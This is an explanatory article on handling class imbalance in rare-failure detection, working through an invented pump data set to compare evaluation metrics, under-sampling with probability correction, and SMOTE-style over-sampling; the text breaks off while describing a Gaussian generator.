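# Class imbalance in rare-failure detection: under-sampling, over-sampling and the limits of synthetic examples

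## What class imbalance is and why rare failures are hard to learn

A data set has class imbalance when one class has far fewer examples than another. Operating records usually have it, because a pump or a payment system works normally almost all the time and the failures that an engineer wants to catch make up a very small share of the log. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, give fraud detection, medical diagnosis and fault diagnosis as typical cases, and note that ordinary learning algorithms tend to favour the common class. The common class, here normal operation, is called the majority class, and the rare one, here failure, is called the minority class.

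Engineers often respond by resampling, or changing the class proportions of the training data. They discard normal records (under-sampling), or they repeat failures or add synthetic ones (over-sampling). The best-known over-sampling method is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which places new failures on the lines between recorded ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works citing it by November 2026. Whether resampling helps depends on why the failures are hard to learn, and class imbalance is only one possible reason.

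### From sensor readings to an alarm

The pump example is an invented data set of 100,000 records, each with readings from 10 sensors and a label, either normal or failure. One hundred records are failures. They belong to five failure types, each a group of failures with a common cause and a common pattern in the data.

| Failure type | Records | Normal records per failure of this type |
|---|---|---|
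| A | 60 | 1,665 |
| B | 33 | about 3,027 |
| C | 5 | 19,980 |
| D | 1 | 99,900 |
| E | 1 | 99,900 |
| F | 0 | undefined |

Types A to E are seen types because each has at least one example in the training data. Type F is an unseen type because it has not yet occurred. When it does, it will show only in sensor 10, which stayed in its normal range in all 100 recorded failures.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, here 0.1%. The imbalance ratio is the number of majority examples for each minority example, here 999. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) defines the same ratio as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. Some papers instead use "imbalance ratio" to mean the minority share, expressed as a percentage.

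A classifier is a rule that turns a record's features, here the sensor readings, into a score. Logistic regression, for instance, multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A decision tree sends the record through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pressure is below 2 bar, until it reaches a final group called a leaf. The score is the share of failures among the training records in that leaf. Training searches for weights or questions that make the scores fit the recorded labels.

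The detector flags every record whose score is above a threshold. Many software packages set this threshold to 0.5 by default, which matters a great deal when failures are rare.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is a very poor measure when failures are rare. *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Fernández, García and colleagues, 2018) recounts an example from the history of SMOTE. In 2000 Nitesh Chawla, then a graduate student, trained a decision tree to find cancerous pixels in mammograms, and it reached an accuracy of about 97%. He then worked out that assigning every pixel to the majority class would have been more accurate, at 97.68%. The tree was also poor at finding the calcifications, which it was meant to detect.

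*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) describes a data set of 11,183 samples, of which 260 are calcifications. The other 10,923 make up 97.68% of the total, so a classifier that never predicts a calcification is 97.68% accurate. In the pump example, a classifier that never predicts a failure is 99.9% accurate.

Weiss (2004), in *Mining with Rarity*, attributes the difficulty to the greater weight of the majority class. When the classes are in the proportion 90 to 10, performance on the majority counts nine times as much as performance on the minority. In the pump example, it counts 999 times as much. Weiss also cites a comparison across 26 data sets in which rules predicting the minority class had two to three times the error rate of rules predicting the majority.

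A learner that minimises the number of errors can find where failures are concentrated and still raise no alarm. Suppose 100 training records fall in one leaf of a decision tree and 30 of them are failures. A record in that leaf is 300 times as likely to be a failure as a record drawn at random, but its score is only 0.30. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector raises no alarm. That gives higher accuracy than flagging the leaf, which would correct 30 errors but add 70.

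The standard is wrong because one error does more harm than the other. In the mammography case, a miss left a cancer undetected, while a false alarm led to further tests. If a missed pump failure costs 99 times as much as a needless inspection, the cheapest policy is to flag every record whose probability of failure exceeds 1%. The leaf with 30 failures in 100 is well above that threshold.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

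Three measures keep the two errors apart, and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out the standard formulas:

- Recall is the share of failures that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures.

Recall looks only at failures and the false positive rate only at normal cases, so neither depends on how common failures are. Precision mixes the two groups, and it does depend on the base rate:

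precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a pump detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 normal records. Its precision is 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8.3%. On a data set with equal numbers of failures and normal records, its precision would be about 98.9%.

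Whether a precision of 8.3% is acceptable depends on what an alarm sets off. The maintenance crew makes about twelve inspections for each failure it finds. That is reasonable if an inspection takes five minutes and the failure floods a building, but impractical if each alarm stops a production line. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the engineer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%, which is hard when many of the false alarms come from rare but harmless events such as start-ups. The detector's accuracy is 98.99%, lower than the 99.9% of a detector that never raises an alarm.

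### Ranking and calibration

All three measures are calculated at a single threshold. As that threshold falls, recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it is the ROC-AUC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, which is the definition used in *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5, whatever the base rate.

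The PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that a random ranking gives a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, which is 0.001 for the pumps. The ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can differ greatly. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, reports a simulation with a rare positive class in which the ROC-AUC is 0.95 but the average precision, a common estimate of the PR-AUC, is 0.32. The pump detector shows why the two can differ. Straight lines from its one operating point to the corners of the ROC plot enclose an area of about 0.945, which looks excellent even though eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

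Many authors conclude that the PR-AUC is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong, and their derivation is worth following. Set the threshold at the score of each failure in turn and record the false positive rate each time. Then:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

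PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

For comparing models, the important difference is that the PR-AUC divides the weight of each false alarm by the share of cases flagged, and the ROC-AUC does not. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false alarm there lowers the PR-AUC a lot, while one further down has little effect. Correcting one misordered pair of neighbouring cases raises the ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the PR-AUC more the higher the pair is ranked.

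The choice between ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depends on how people will use the scores. PR-AUC suits a crew that can inspect only the 20 most suspicious pumps a week, because it gives the most weight to the top of the list. When missing a failure is the worse error, the improvements that matter most are among failures with low scores, and PR-AUC gives these too little weight, however rare failures are. Saito and Rehmsmeier are still right that a high ROC-AUC can give a false impression of how many alarms will be genuine. Reporting the precision at the threshold in use corrects this.

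Neither area measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated detector, about 2% of the records assigned a 2% probability of failure do fail. A detector can rank records perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Squaring every score, for example, changes a predicted 10% to 1% but keeps the records in the same order, so both areas stay the same. An engineer who weighs the cost of an inspection against the cost of a failure needs accurate probabilities, which a good ranking does not provide.

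### Three kinds of rarity

"Failures are rare" can mean three things, and the remedies differ.

Failures make up 0.1% of the pump records. The imbalance ratio measures this low proportion, which causes the problems with accuracy and with the threshold of 0.5. But a low proportion need not mean few examples. In Weiss's example, a class that makes up 1% of a data set has 10 examples if there are a thousand records and 100,000 if there are ten million. A learner with 100,000 recorded failures has plenty of examples, however many normal records there are.

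The pump data hold only 100 failures, and adding more normal records does little to make up for that. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that, for rare-event data, the error of the estimated weights shrinks with the square root of the number of rare cases, not the total number of records. To halve the error, the engineer would need about 400 failures.

Recall is also hard to measure precisely when the test set contains few failures. If a detector flags 48 out of 60 test failures, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of roughly 68% to 88%. If it flags 4 out of 5, recall is again 80%, but the interval runs from about 38% to 96%, so the detector could be poor or excellent.

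**Types with few or no examples.** The minority class usually contains several sub-groups. Weiss calls the small ones rare cases, such as the few patients in a cancer blood test whose rare form of the disease has its own pattern of results. A data set with 100 pump failures can still have very few examples of some types. If 93 of the failures are types A and B, a detector that flags all of those and nothing else has a recall of 93% but misses every failure of the other three types in the data.

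Types D and E are also hard to evaluate. Type D has a single record, so an engineer who trains on it has none left for testing, and one who saves it for testing has to train without any example of type D. A lone record is also hard to distinguish from a mistake. In an example drawn by Weiss, two mislabelled points are enough to stop a learner from picking up a small sub-group, while four have no effect on a large one. Type F has no records to learn from or test on.

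Collecting more failures eases the overall shortage but may not help with a particular type. Another thousand records of type A would multiply the number of failures by eleven and raise their proportion to about 1.1%, but the data would contain no more information about types D and F than before.

### Overlap and small clusters

Even when the proportion and number of minority examples are fixed, some minority classes are far easier to learn than others. Much of the difference comes from class overlap, where failures and normal records have similar readings, and from the break-up of the minority class into small clusters. Learners tend to cover each cluster with a separate small disjunct, a rule that covers few examples, and these rules are wrong much more often than rules that cover many. *Class imbalances versus small disjuncts* (Jo and Japkowicz, 2004) belongs to a line of work that generated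 artificial data and varied the imbalance, the size of the training set and the number of clusters in each class.

Napierala and Stefanowski (2015), in *Types of minority class examples and their influence on learning classifiers*, review earlier work and report that very small sub-groups were an important reason learning failed. They also describe other researchers' experiments with two round clusters, one per class, in which moving the clusters closer together harmed learning more than making one class rarer.

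In their own study, they examined the same question on 26 real data sets. They classified each minority example by how many of its five nearest neighbours belonged to its own class: examples with four or five were safe, those with two or three were borderline, those with one were usually counted as rare, and those with none were outliers. They then compared the recall of six learning algorithms, one of them in two versions.

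In the *nursery* data set, the minority class makes up only 2.53% of the records, but its examples are mostly safe, and the best algorithm reached a recall of 99.4%. In *hsv*, a medical data set, the minority share is 11.48%, yet no algorithm achieved a recall above 2%. The number of minority examples could account for much of this gap, since *hsv* has only about 14 and *nursery* has about 328.

In the same study, *new-thyroid* has about 35 minority examples, mostly safe, and recall ranged from 86.7% to 99.5%. *Balance-scale* has about 49, nearly all outliers among the majority, and the best recall was 0.8%. The important difference is where the minority examples lie. The two base rates differ by a factor of about two, but that can hardly explain such a large gap in recall, because *nursery* is learnable with a lower base rate than either.

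Some methods still perform poorly when the classes are well separated. On *nursery*, the nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a record by the most similar training records, found only 41.1% of the minority class.

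## Under-sampling: discarding normal examples

Under-sampling balances the classes in the pump example by keeping all 100 failures and 100 of the 99,900 normal records, and discarding the other 99,800. Discarding most of the normal records often does little harm to a model of known failures, though for some purposes it is wasteful.

### Ways of choosing what to discard

In random under-sampling, every normal record has the same chance of being kept. The engineer picks a target ratio of normal records to failures, draws enough normal records at random to reach it, adds all the failures and trains on the result. The test data must keep their original proportions, because a balanced test set would make precision look far too high.

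NearMiss keeps the normal records that lie close to failures, since a detector is most likely to confuse these. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) describes the basic rule, which Mani and Zhang proposed in 2003. For each normal record, the algorithm averages the distances to the three nearest failures, then it keeps the records with the smallest averages. This works badly around a lone failure. A normal record right beside the single type D failure may be far from the next two failures, so its average is large and NearMiss will probably discard it. The type D failure then has no normal records around it, and nothing in the training data stops the classifier from flagging the whole neighbourhood.

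A Tomek link is a pair of records from different classes, each of which is the other's nearest neighbour. The algorithm finds every such pair and deletes the normal record. This removes some normal records near the border between the classes but cannot balance them. Barring ties, each failure has only one nearest neighbour, so a single pass over the pump data, which has 100 failures, deletes at most 100 normal records and lowers the imbalance ratio at most from 999 to 998. Some of the deleted records may also be good evidence that a reading is ambiguous, and without them the detector will be too confident near the border.

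With random under-sampling, the detector depends on which 100 normal records happened to stay. EasyEnsemble reduces that dependence in three steps:

1. Draw several random subsets of the normal records, each as large as the failure class.
2. Combine each subset with all the failures and train a boosted classifier on it. Boosting adds up many simple rules, and each new rule concentrates on the records that the earlier ones got wrong.
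3. Add up the scores of all the classifiers.

With ten subsets, the pump detector learns from up to 1,000 normal records, although each classifier trains on only 100 of them. Combining the classifiers' scores removes much of the noise from the choice of normal records. The noise from having only 100 failures remains, because every classifier trains on the same failures.

### The shift in predicted probabilities

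A model trained on balanced pump data, where half of all records are failures, predicts failure probabilities that are far too high for real data, but a short formula corrects them.

Take all the records with one particular set of sensor readings, and let p be the share of them that are failures. The engineer keeps all of these failures and a random fraction b of the normal records. The share of failures in what remains is

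q = p / (p + b(1 − p))

and this is what the model learns. The change is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of normal operation:

q / (1 − q) = (1/b) × p / (1 − p)

Discarding normal records therefore multiplies the odds by 1/b, whatever the readings. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = bq / (bq + 1 − q)

In the pump example b is 100/99,900, or 1/999.

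| Model output after balancing (q) | True probability of failure (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | about 0.9% |
| 0.99 | about 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

An output of 0.5 means that the record is only as likely to be a failure as the average record. A crew that should inspect whenever the true probability exceeds 1%, as in the earlier cost example, needs a threshold of about 0.91 on this output. If the crew left the threshold at 0.5, it would inspect every pump with above-average risk.

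Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this formula for classifiers in general. Statisticians had long used a version of it in case-control studies, which compare all the available patients with a sample of healthy people. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, note that epidemiologists usually credit it to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke, and econometricians to a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman. In logistic regression, the engineer only has to change the constant, which for the pumps means subtracting the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9, from it.

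An alternative is to count each remaining normal record 999 times during training, so that the 100 records represent the original 99,900. King and Zeng report that this works better when the model has the wrong form, but gives somewhat noisier estimates when the form is right. The usual method of calculating standard errors also gives badly wrong results with this weighting.

The formula assumes that a normal record's chance of being kept does not depend on its readings. NearMiss and Tomek links break this assumption because both use the readings to choose which records to drop. Engineers can also break it by accident. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver-cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of the general population. The two groups differ in how likely they are to seek health care, as well as in the disease. An engineer who took pump failures from every site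 but normal records from only one would have the same problem.

If the fraction b is unknown, the engineer can estimate a correction from data with the original class proportions. Platt scaling does this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's output. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* (2025) describes the uncorrected predictions as severely biased and examines the limits of Platt scaling. One likely difficulty is that the exact correction, as the algebra above shows, adds a constant to the log-odds of q, which a logistic regression can reproduce only if its input is the log-odds of q rather than q itself.

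### Why most normal records add little

Suppose the engineer wants to estimate how far the average pressure in failing pumps differs from that in normal ones. If pressure varies equally in both classes, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

1 / (number of failures) + 1 / (number of normal records)

With 100 failures and 99,900 normal records, nearly all of the variance comes from the failures. Cutting the normal records to 500 raises the variance by only about 20%, but cutting them to 100 doubles it.

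*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* proves a similar result for the weights in a logistic regression. In the limit of large data sets, under-sampling loses no accuracy if the remaining normal records still far outnumber the failures, but it does lose accuracy if the two numbers are similar. The paper illustrates this with simulated data sets of 100,000 records, about 0.4% of them events. Keeping 0.5% of the non-events, which made the classes roughly equal, lost a significant amount of information. Keeping more than 10%, or about 25 non-events for each event, gave almost the same accuracy as the full data.

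King and Zeng reached a similar conclusion by considering the cost of collecting data. They had 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, 1,042 of them for pairs at war, and argued that researchers could do without nearly 300,000 of the peaceful records with little loss. When each extra record costs money, their rule of thumb is to collect no more than about two to five non-events for each event. If normal records are free, as they usually are in an operating log, King and Zeng recommend using as many as possible.

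*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends the theory to non-linear models, including neural networks. Both sets of proofs assume that the event is improbable whatever the readings are. This assumption is reasonable for advertising clicks, but doubtful for pumps if some readings make failure almost certain.

Keeping more normal records also helps precision, which depends on the few normal records that score highest. For half its alarms to be genuine at a recall of 90%, the pump detector can flag only the 90 or so highest-scoring normal records. A random sample of 100 normal records contains, on average, 0.09 of these, so the model learns almost nothing about the records most likely to cause false alarms.

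### Local case-control sampling

Local case-control sampling, which Fithian and Hastie introduced, tries to keep those difficult records. It starts from a rough first model, called the pilot, which could be yesterday's detector or a model fitted to a small weighted sample. The pilot gives each record an estimated probability of failure, r. The procedure is then:

1. Keep each normal record with probability r and each failure with probability 1 − r.
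2. Fit a logistic regression to the remaining records.
3. Add the pilot's constant and weights to the fitted ones.

A normal record with an r of 0.01% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept, and one with an r of 30% has a 3 in 10 chance. If the pilot is well calibrated, its probabilities for all 100,000 pump records add up to about 100, so the procedure keeps fewer than 100 normal records on average. Random balancing keeps at least as many, but the normal records kept here are mostly ones that resemble failures. Because failures are scarce, the engineer can also keep all of them and weight each by 1 − r.

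The third step works because the selection multiplies each record's odds of being a failure by (1 − r)/r. If the pilot is exactly right, this factor cancels the true odds, and each remaining record is equally likely to be a failure or normal. The second model therefore fits only the pilot's error, and adding the two models together gives the full estimate.

Fithian and Hastie prove that if the model has the right form and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data, local case-control estimates have exactly twice the variance of full-data estimates. Multiplying all the selection probabilities by five makes the sample about three times as large and cuts the excess variance from 100% to 20% of the full-data variance. In a simulation with 50 features, the total variance of the weights was 0.039 with local case-control sampling and 0.87 with ordinary balancing, even though ordinary balancing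 received extra records to compensate for not using a pilot.

Local case-control sampling also helps when the model has the wrong form, in which case balancing the classes can reverse a conclusion. Fithian and Hastie invent a disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk of people with a family history and lowers everyone else's, then fit a logistic regression with no term for this interaction. On the full population, nearly all the appreciable risk is among people with a family history, so in the fitted model oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. Balancing raises everyone's odds, which gives more influence to the much larger group without a family history, and oatmeal then multiplies the odds by 0.44. Correcting the model's constant does not help, because the error is in the weight on oatmeal. With enough data, local case-control sampling recovers the full-population answer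 if its pilot model does.

Wang and colleagues look for the best rule for choosing which normal records to keep when the engineer must cut them to about the number of failures. Their rule sets each record's chance of being kept by multiplying the pilot model's predicted probability of failure by a measure of how strongly the record would affect the fitted model. Because these chances differ, the engineer then corrects the log-odds separately for each record. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a click data set with more than 0.3 trillion records, a size at which discarding data saves a great deal of storage and computing time.

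### When discarding data improves the detector

Discarding normal examples sometimes improves a detector instead of slightly weakening it. Correcting the predicted probabilities never changes the order of the records, so any improvement in ranking must come from how the model makes errors.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that balancing makes some records easier to rank. In the pump example, it moves true probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% to about 0.50 and 0.67, so an estimation error of a given size is less likely to swap them. It also moves 50% and 60% to 0.9990 and 0.9993, where a swap is more likely. Balancing widens the gaps between true probabilities below about 3% and narrows them above that. The smaller training set also makes estimation errors larger, so balancing helps only where the wider gaps outweigh the larger errors.

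In their simulation with 5% positives, 89% of the test points met that condition. For these points, balancing raised the rank correlation with the true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75. With 25% positives, about a third of the points failed the condition, and their correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.87. They conclude that there is no reason to make a 50/50 split the default. Their argument also assumes that errors are equally large at low and high probabilities. In logistic regression, the errors act on the log-odds, which balancing only shifts by a constant, so the stretching should not help.

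Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, found a different mechanism. They study the error rate of the group with the highest error, for classifiers that separate the training data perfectly. Such a classifier tends to place its boundary midway between the convex hulls of the two classes (the smallest convex regions that contain each class's points). With a single sensor, the boundary lies halfway between the highest normal reading and the lowest failure reading.

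Suppose both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with normal readings centred on −3.5 and failures on 3.5. The highest of 99,900 normal readings is typically about 0.9, which is 4.4 above the centre. The lowest of 100 failure readings is typically about 1.0, only 2.5 below the centre. The boundary therefore falls near 0.95, and the detector misses about 0.5% of future failures. If the engineer keeps only 100 normal records, their highest reading is typically near −1.0, so the boundary moves to about 0 and the detector misses about 0.02% of failures. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this benefit disappears for distributions without tails, such as one spread evenly between two limits, because the most extreme readings in large and small samples are then almost equally far from the centre.

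In this example, the engineer could get the same result by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold is not enough when the imbalance is between groups inside each class, because the extra records then tilt the boundary as well as shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this case on two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, and the rare groups have the opposite background. Discarding images until the groups were equal raised accuracy on the worst group from 63% to 88%. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

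These gains required discarding less data than the title suggests. The researchers trained the whole network on all the images, then used the balanced subset only to retrain its last layer. They also needed to know which group each image belonged to. For the pumps, the natural groups are the failure types, and balancing down to the size of type D would leave one record of each type.

### Losing rare normal states

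Normal operation also has rare forms, such as start-ups, annual tests and unusually cold days. Suppose 200 of the 99,900 normal pump records come from start-ups. If the engineer keeps 100 normal records at random, the chance that none of them is a start-up is about 82%. If low pressure is a sign of failure but also occurs at every start-up, a classifier trained without start-up records will probably raise a false alarm each time a pump starts.

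Discarding normal examples does more damage to a novelty detector, which models normal data and flags whatever departs from it, because any normal state missing from its training data may look abnormal. Suppose a simple detector flags a pump whenever sensor 10, the only one that reveals type F, goes outside the range in the training data. If the readings vary continuously and conditions do not change, a new normal reading has a 2 in 101 chance of falling outside the range of 100 earlier ones, which means about 1,980 false alarms in 100,000 new normal records. With the range of all 99,900 normal records, the expected number is about two.

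The engineer can therefore under-sample the classifier's training data and still train the novelty detector on every normal record. It also helps the classifier to sample each known operating state separately, so that some start-up records always remain, and to weight each record by the inverse of its probability of being kept.

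## Over-sampling: repeating failures and interpolating between them

Over-sampling keeps all 99,900 normal pump records and adds copied or synthetic failures until the classes reach the ratio the engineer wants.

### Duplicating failures

To balance the pump data by duplication, the engineer includes each of the 100 failures 999 times. This is nearly the same as class weighting, which makes an error on a failure count more during training. For logistic regression the two are identical, because training adds up the errors, and 999 equal errors sum to 999 times one error. Duplication also inflates the predicted probabilities as much as balancing by under-sampling does, and the same formula corrects them.

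Duplicated failures can make a decision tree overfit. Many tree algorithms require each leaf to hold a minimum number of records, say five, which stops the tree from building a rule around one isolated failure. Five copies of that failure meet the minimum. Because the copies have identical readings, a few splits can separate them from the surrounding normal records and produce a leaf that contains only failures. The leaf covers so little space that a new failure with slightly different readings will probably fall outside it.

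Chawla and colleagues illustrate this with the mammogram data. Three calcifications lay in a region that the tree had assigned to the majority class, and after duplication the tree drew very small regions around them. The researchers then increased the number of calcifications by 100% to 500%. At the higher amounts, duplication produced much larger trees than SMOTE, and those larger trees found fewer calcifications.

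### How SMOTE creates a failure

The idea for SMOTE came from handwriting recognition, where researchers had enlarged a training set by rotating and skewing images of characters. Those operations suit images but not a table of sensor readings. SMOTE works on the numbers themselves:

1. Choose a recorded failure, the seed.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the other failures, usually with k = 5.
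3. Choose one of these neighbours at random, the partner.
4. Draw a random number w between 0 and 1.
5. Place the new failure at seed + w × (partner − seed).

In the 2002 paper's example, the seed is (6, 4) and the partner is (4, 3), so partner minus seed is (−2, −1). If w is 0.3, the new failure is at (6 − 0.6, 4 − 0.3) = (5.4, 3.7). If w is 0.5, it is halfway, at (5, 3.5). A decision tree trained on these in-between points tends to form one larger region instead of several tiny ones.

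The paper's text uses a single w for the whole record, but its pseudo-code draws a new random number for each feature. With 0.3 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, the new failure is at (5.4, 3.2), which is off the line. If pressure and flow always fall in step in a failing pump, a single w preserves that pattern, but separate draws break it. The algorithm in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) uses a single w.

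Balancing the pump data with SMOTE requires 99,800 new failures, or 998 from each seed. Each seed has only five possible partners, so about 200 new failures lie on the line to each partner, and all 99,800 lie on at most 500 lines. Many of these lines connect different types of failure. There are only five type C failures, so each has at least one partner of another type. Types D and E have one record each, so all their partners are of other types.

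The choice of neighbours also depends on the units of measurement. SMOTE uses straight-line distance, so if pressure is in pascals and temperature in degrees, differences in pressure will dominate the distance. Engineers usually avoid this by first rescaling every sensor's readings to a similar spread.

Categorical features such as the pump's manufacturer can't be interpolated, because there is no point halfway between two manufacturers. Chawla and colleagues proposed an extension, SMOTE-NC, which interpolates only the numerical features and gives the new record the most common category among the seed's neighbours. When measuring distance, it adds a penalty for each category that differs. The penalty is based on the median standard deviation of the numerical features in the minority class, so a different category counts about as much as a typical difference in a reading.

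### The 2002 experiments

Chawla and colleagues tested SMOTE on nine data sets. The smallest minority class had 41 examples, and the highest imbalance ratio was about 52, far below the pump data's 999. They compared SMOTE combined with random under-sampling against under-sampling alone. They traced each ROC curve by training a new classifier at each level of under-sampling, instead of moving one classifier's threshold.

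For eight of the data sets, they report the ROC-AUC of C4.5, a decision tree algorithm, averaged over ten-fold cross-validation. They tried one to six amounts of SMOTE on each.

| Data set | Under-sampling alone | Best result with SMOTE | Amounts of SMOTE that beat under-sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.724 | 0.731 | 1 of 1 |
| Phoneme | 0.862 | 0.866 | 2 of 2 |
| Satimage | 0.890 | 0.898 | 5 of 5 |
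| Forest Cover | 0.981 | 0.985 | 5 of 5 |
| Oil | 0.852 | 0.854 | 1 of 5 |
| Mammography | 0.926 | 0.933 | 4 of 5 |
| E-state (drug screening) | 0.681 | 0.683 | 1 of 5 |
| Can (crushed can) | 0.954 | 0.956 | 1 of 6 |

The best SMOTE result is higher on every data set, but never by more than 0.008. Picking the best of several amounts of over-sampling after seeing the scores also favours SMOTE. On Oil, E-state and Can, an engineer who had picked the amount in advance would probably have done slightly worse than with under-sampling alone.

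The ninth data set, Adult, has both numerical and categorical features. SMOTE-NC did worse on it than plain under-sampling, and SMOTE on the numerical features alone did no better than under-sampling. Chawla and colleagues suspected that some features varied so much within the minority class that the synthetic examples overlapped with the majority class.

"SMOTE: Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique" also compares SMOTE with two ways of giving minority errors more weight, which are changing the loss ratio in Ripper, a rule learner, and changing the assumed class proportions in naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The paper reports that SMOTE was best in all but four of 48 experiments. On one data set, Phoneme, SMOTE with under-sampling also gave a better ROC curve throughout than lowering the threshold at the leaves of the decision tree. Later studies with stronger learners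 are much less favourable to SMOTE.

### Six decisions and the variants that change them

Hundreds of variants of SMOTE exist, and their names reveal little about how they work. To make them easier to compare, Intharah and colleagues split SMOTE into six decisions and recorded which of these change in each of 37 methods, including SMOTE itself.

| Decision | Choice in SMOTE | Methods that change it |
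|---|---|---|
| Which failures become seeds | All, with equal weight | 24 |
| How many new failures each seed gets | The same number for each | 21 |
| Which partner to use | Any of the five nearest failures, at random | 22 |
| Where to place the new failure | Anywhere on the line, at random | 13 |
| What to remove afterwards | Nothing | 12 |
| When to run the generator | Once, before training | 8 |

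Borderline-SMOTE (Han, Wang and Mao, 2005) mainly changes which failures are used as seeds. For each failure, it finds the nearest records of either class and counts how many are normal. The failure becomes a seed only if at least half, but not all, of these neighbours are normal. The reasoning is that a failure surrounded by other failures is already easy to classify, and one surrounded entirely by normal records may be a mistake.

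A second version of Borderline-SMOTE also allows a normal record as the partner. The new failure then lies at most halfway from the seed to the normal record. Han and colleagues report higher recall for both versions than for SMOTE or duplication.

ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) generates new failures from each existing failure in proportion to the number of normal records among its neighbours. If it checks five neighbours, a failure with five normal neighbours gets five times as many new failures as one with a single normal neighbour.

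If all the neighbours of the lone type D failure are normal, Borderline-SMOTE creates nothing from it, while ADASYN gives it the largest possible share of the synthetic examples. Using ADASYN makes sense if type D is a real failure type, but if the record is mislabelled, it makes more sense to create nothing from it. Nobody can tell from the data which is true, so an engineer should find out what happened to that pump before using either method.

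Variants that change how the partner is chosen often try to avoid interpolating between unrelated failures. Cluster-SMOTE groups the failures into clusters and interpolates only within each cluster. When the failure types are known, the engineer can run SMOTE on each type separately. For the pumps, this works for types A and B, and for type C with k reduced to four, but not for types D and E, where a failure has no partner of the same type.

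Sakho and colleagues change only how SMOTE chooses k, the number of nearest neighbors it uses. They try every value from 1 to 15 and several larger ones, and keep the one that does best in cross-validation. Tuning did not consistently improve detection, and on one data set it took about 120 seconds, compared with 6 for ordinary SMOTE.

Other variants change where they put the new failure. Safe-Level-SMOTE puts it closer to the end of the line with more failures around it. Geometric SMOTE replaces the line with a ball around the seed, so new failures can also appear to either side of the line. The ball's radius depends on the distance to the partner.

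SMOTE-Tomek runs SMOTE and then cleans the result by deleting both records in every Tomek link, not only the normal one. After balancing, the pump data can contain many thousands of these links, because SMOTE may have put synthetic failures right next to normal records. The cleaning removes many of these synthetic failures, but it can also delete recorded ones. With only 100 recorded failures, it is safer to let the cleaning delete only synthetic failures and normal records.

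The last decision is when to generate the synthetic failures. SMOTEBoost runs SMOTE again in every round of boosting, so each new rule trains on a different set.

The engineer must set aside the test data before using any variant of over-sampling. Otherwise the training data will contain copies of test failures, or points on the lines between test and training failures, and the detector's scores will be too high. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 37% of published applications made this mistake by resampling the whole data set before splitting it, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 48%. They also cite a review of studies predicting premature birth, which found more than 20 with near-perfect scores that fell sharply when the data were split first.

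Newer variants tend to change more of the six decisions at once. Variants published up to 2009 changed 1.7 on average, and those published since 2018 changed 3.6. If a variant with new rules for seeds, partners, placement and filtering does better than SMOTE, we can't tell from the comparison which rule helped. Extra rules can also make a variant slower, and two recent variants took about 39 times as long as SMOTE.

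### Generators that do not interpolate between two failures

A different approach is to estimate how failures are distributed and draw new ones from that estimate. Multivariate Gaussian SMOTE (MGS), which Sakho and colleagues propose, does this locally:

1. Choose a recorded failure at random.
2. Find its K nearest neighbours among the failures.
3. Calculate the average of this group and its covariance matrix, which describes how much each reading varies and which readings vary together.
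4. Draw a new failure from the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with that average and covariance.

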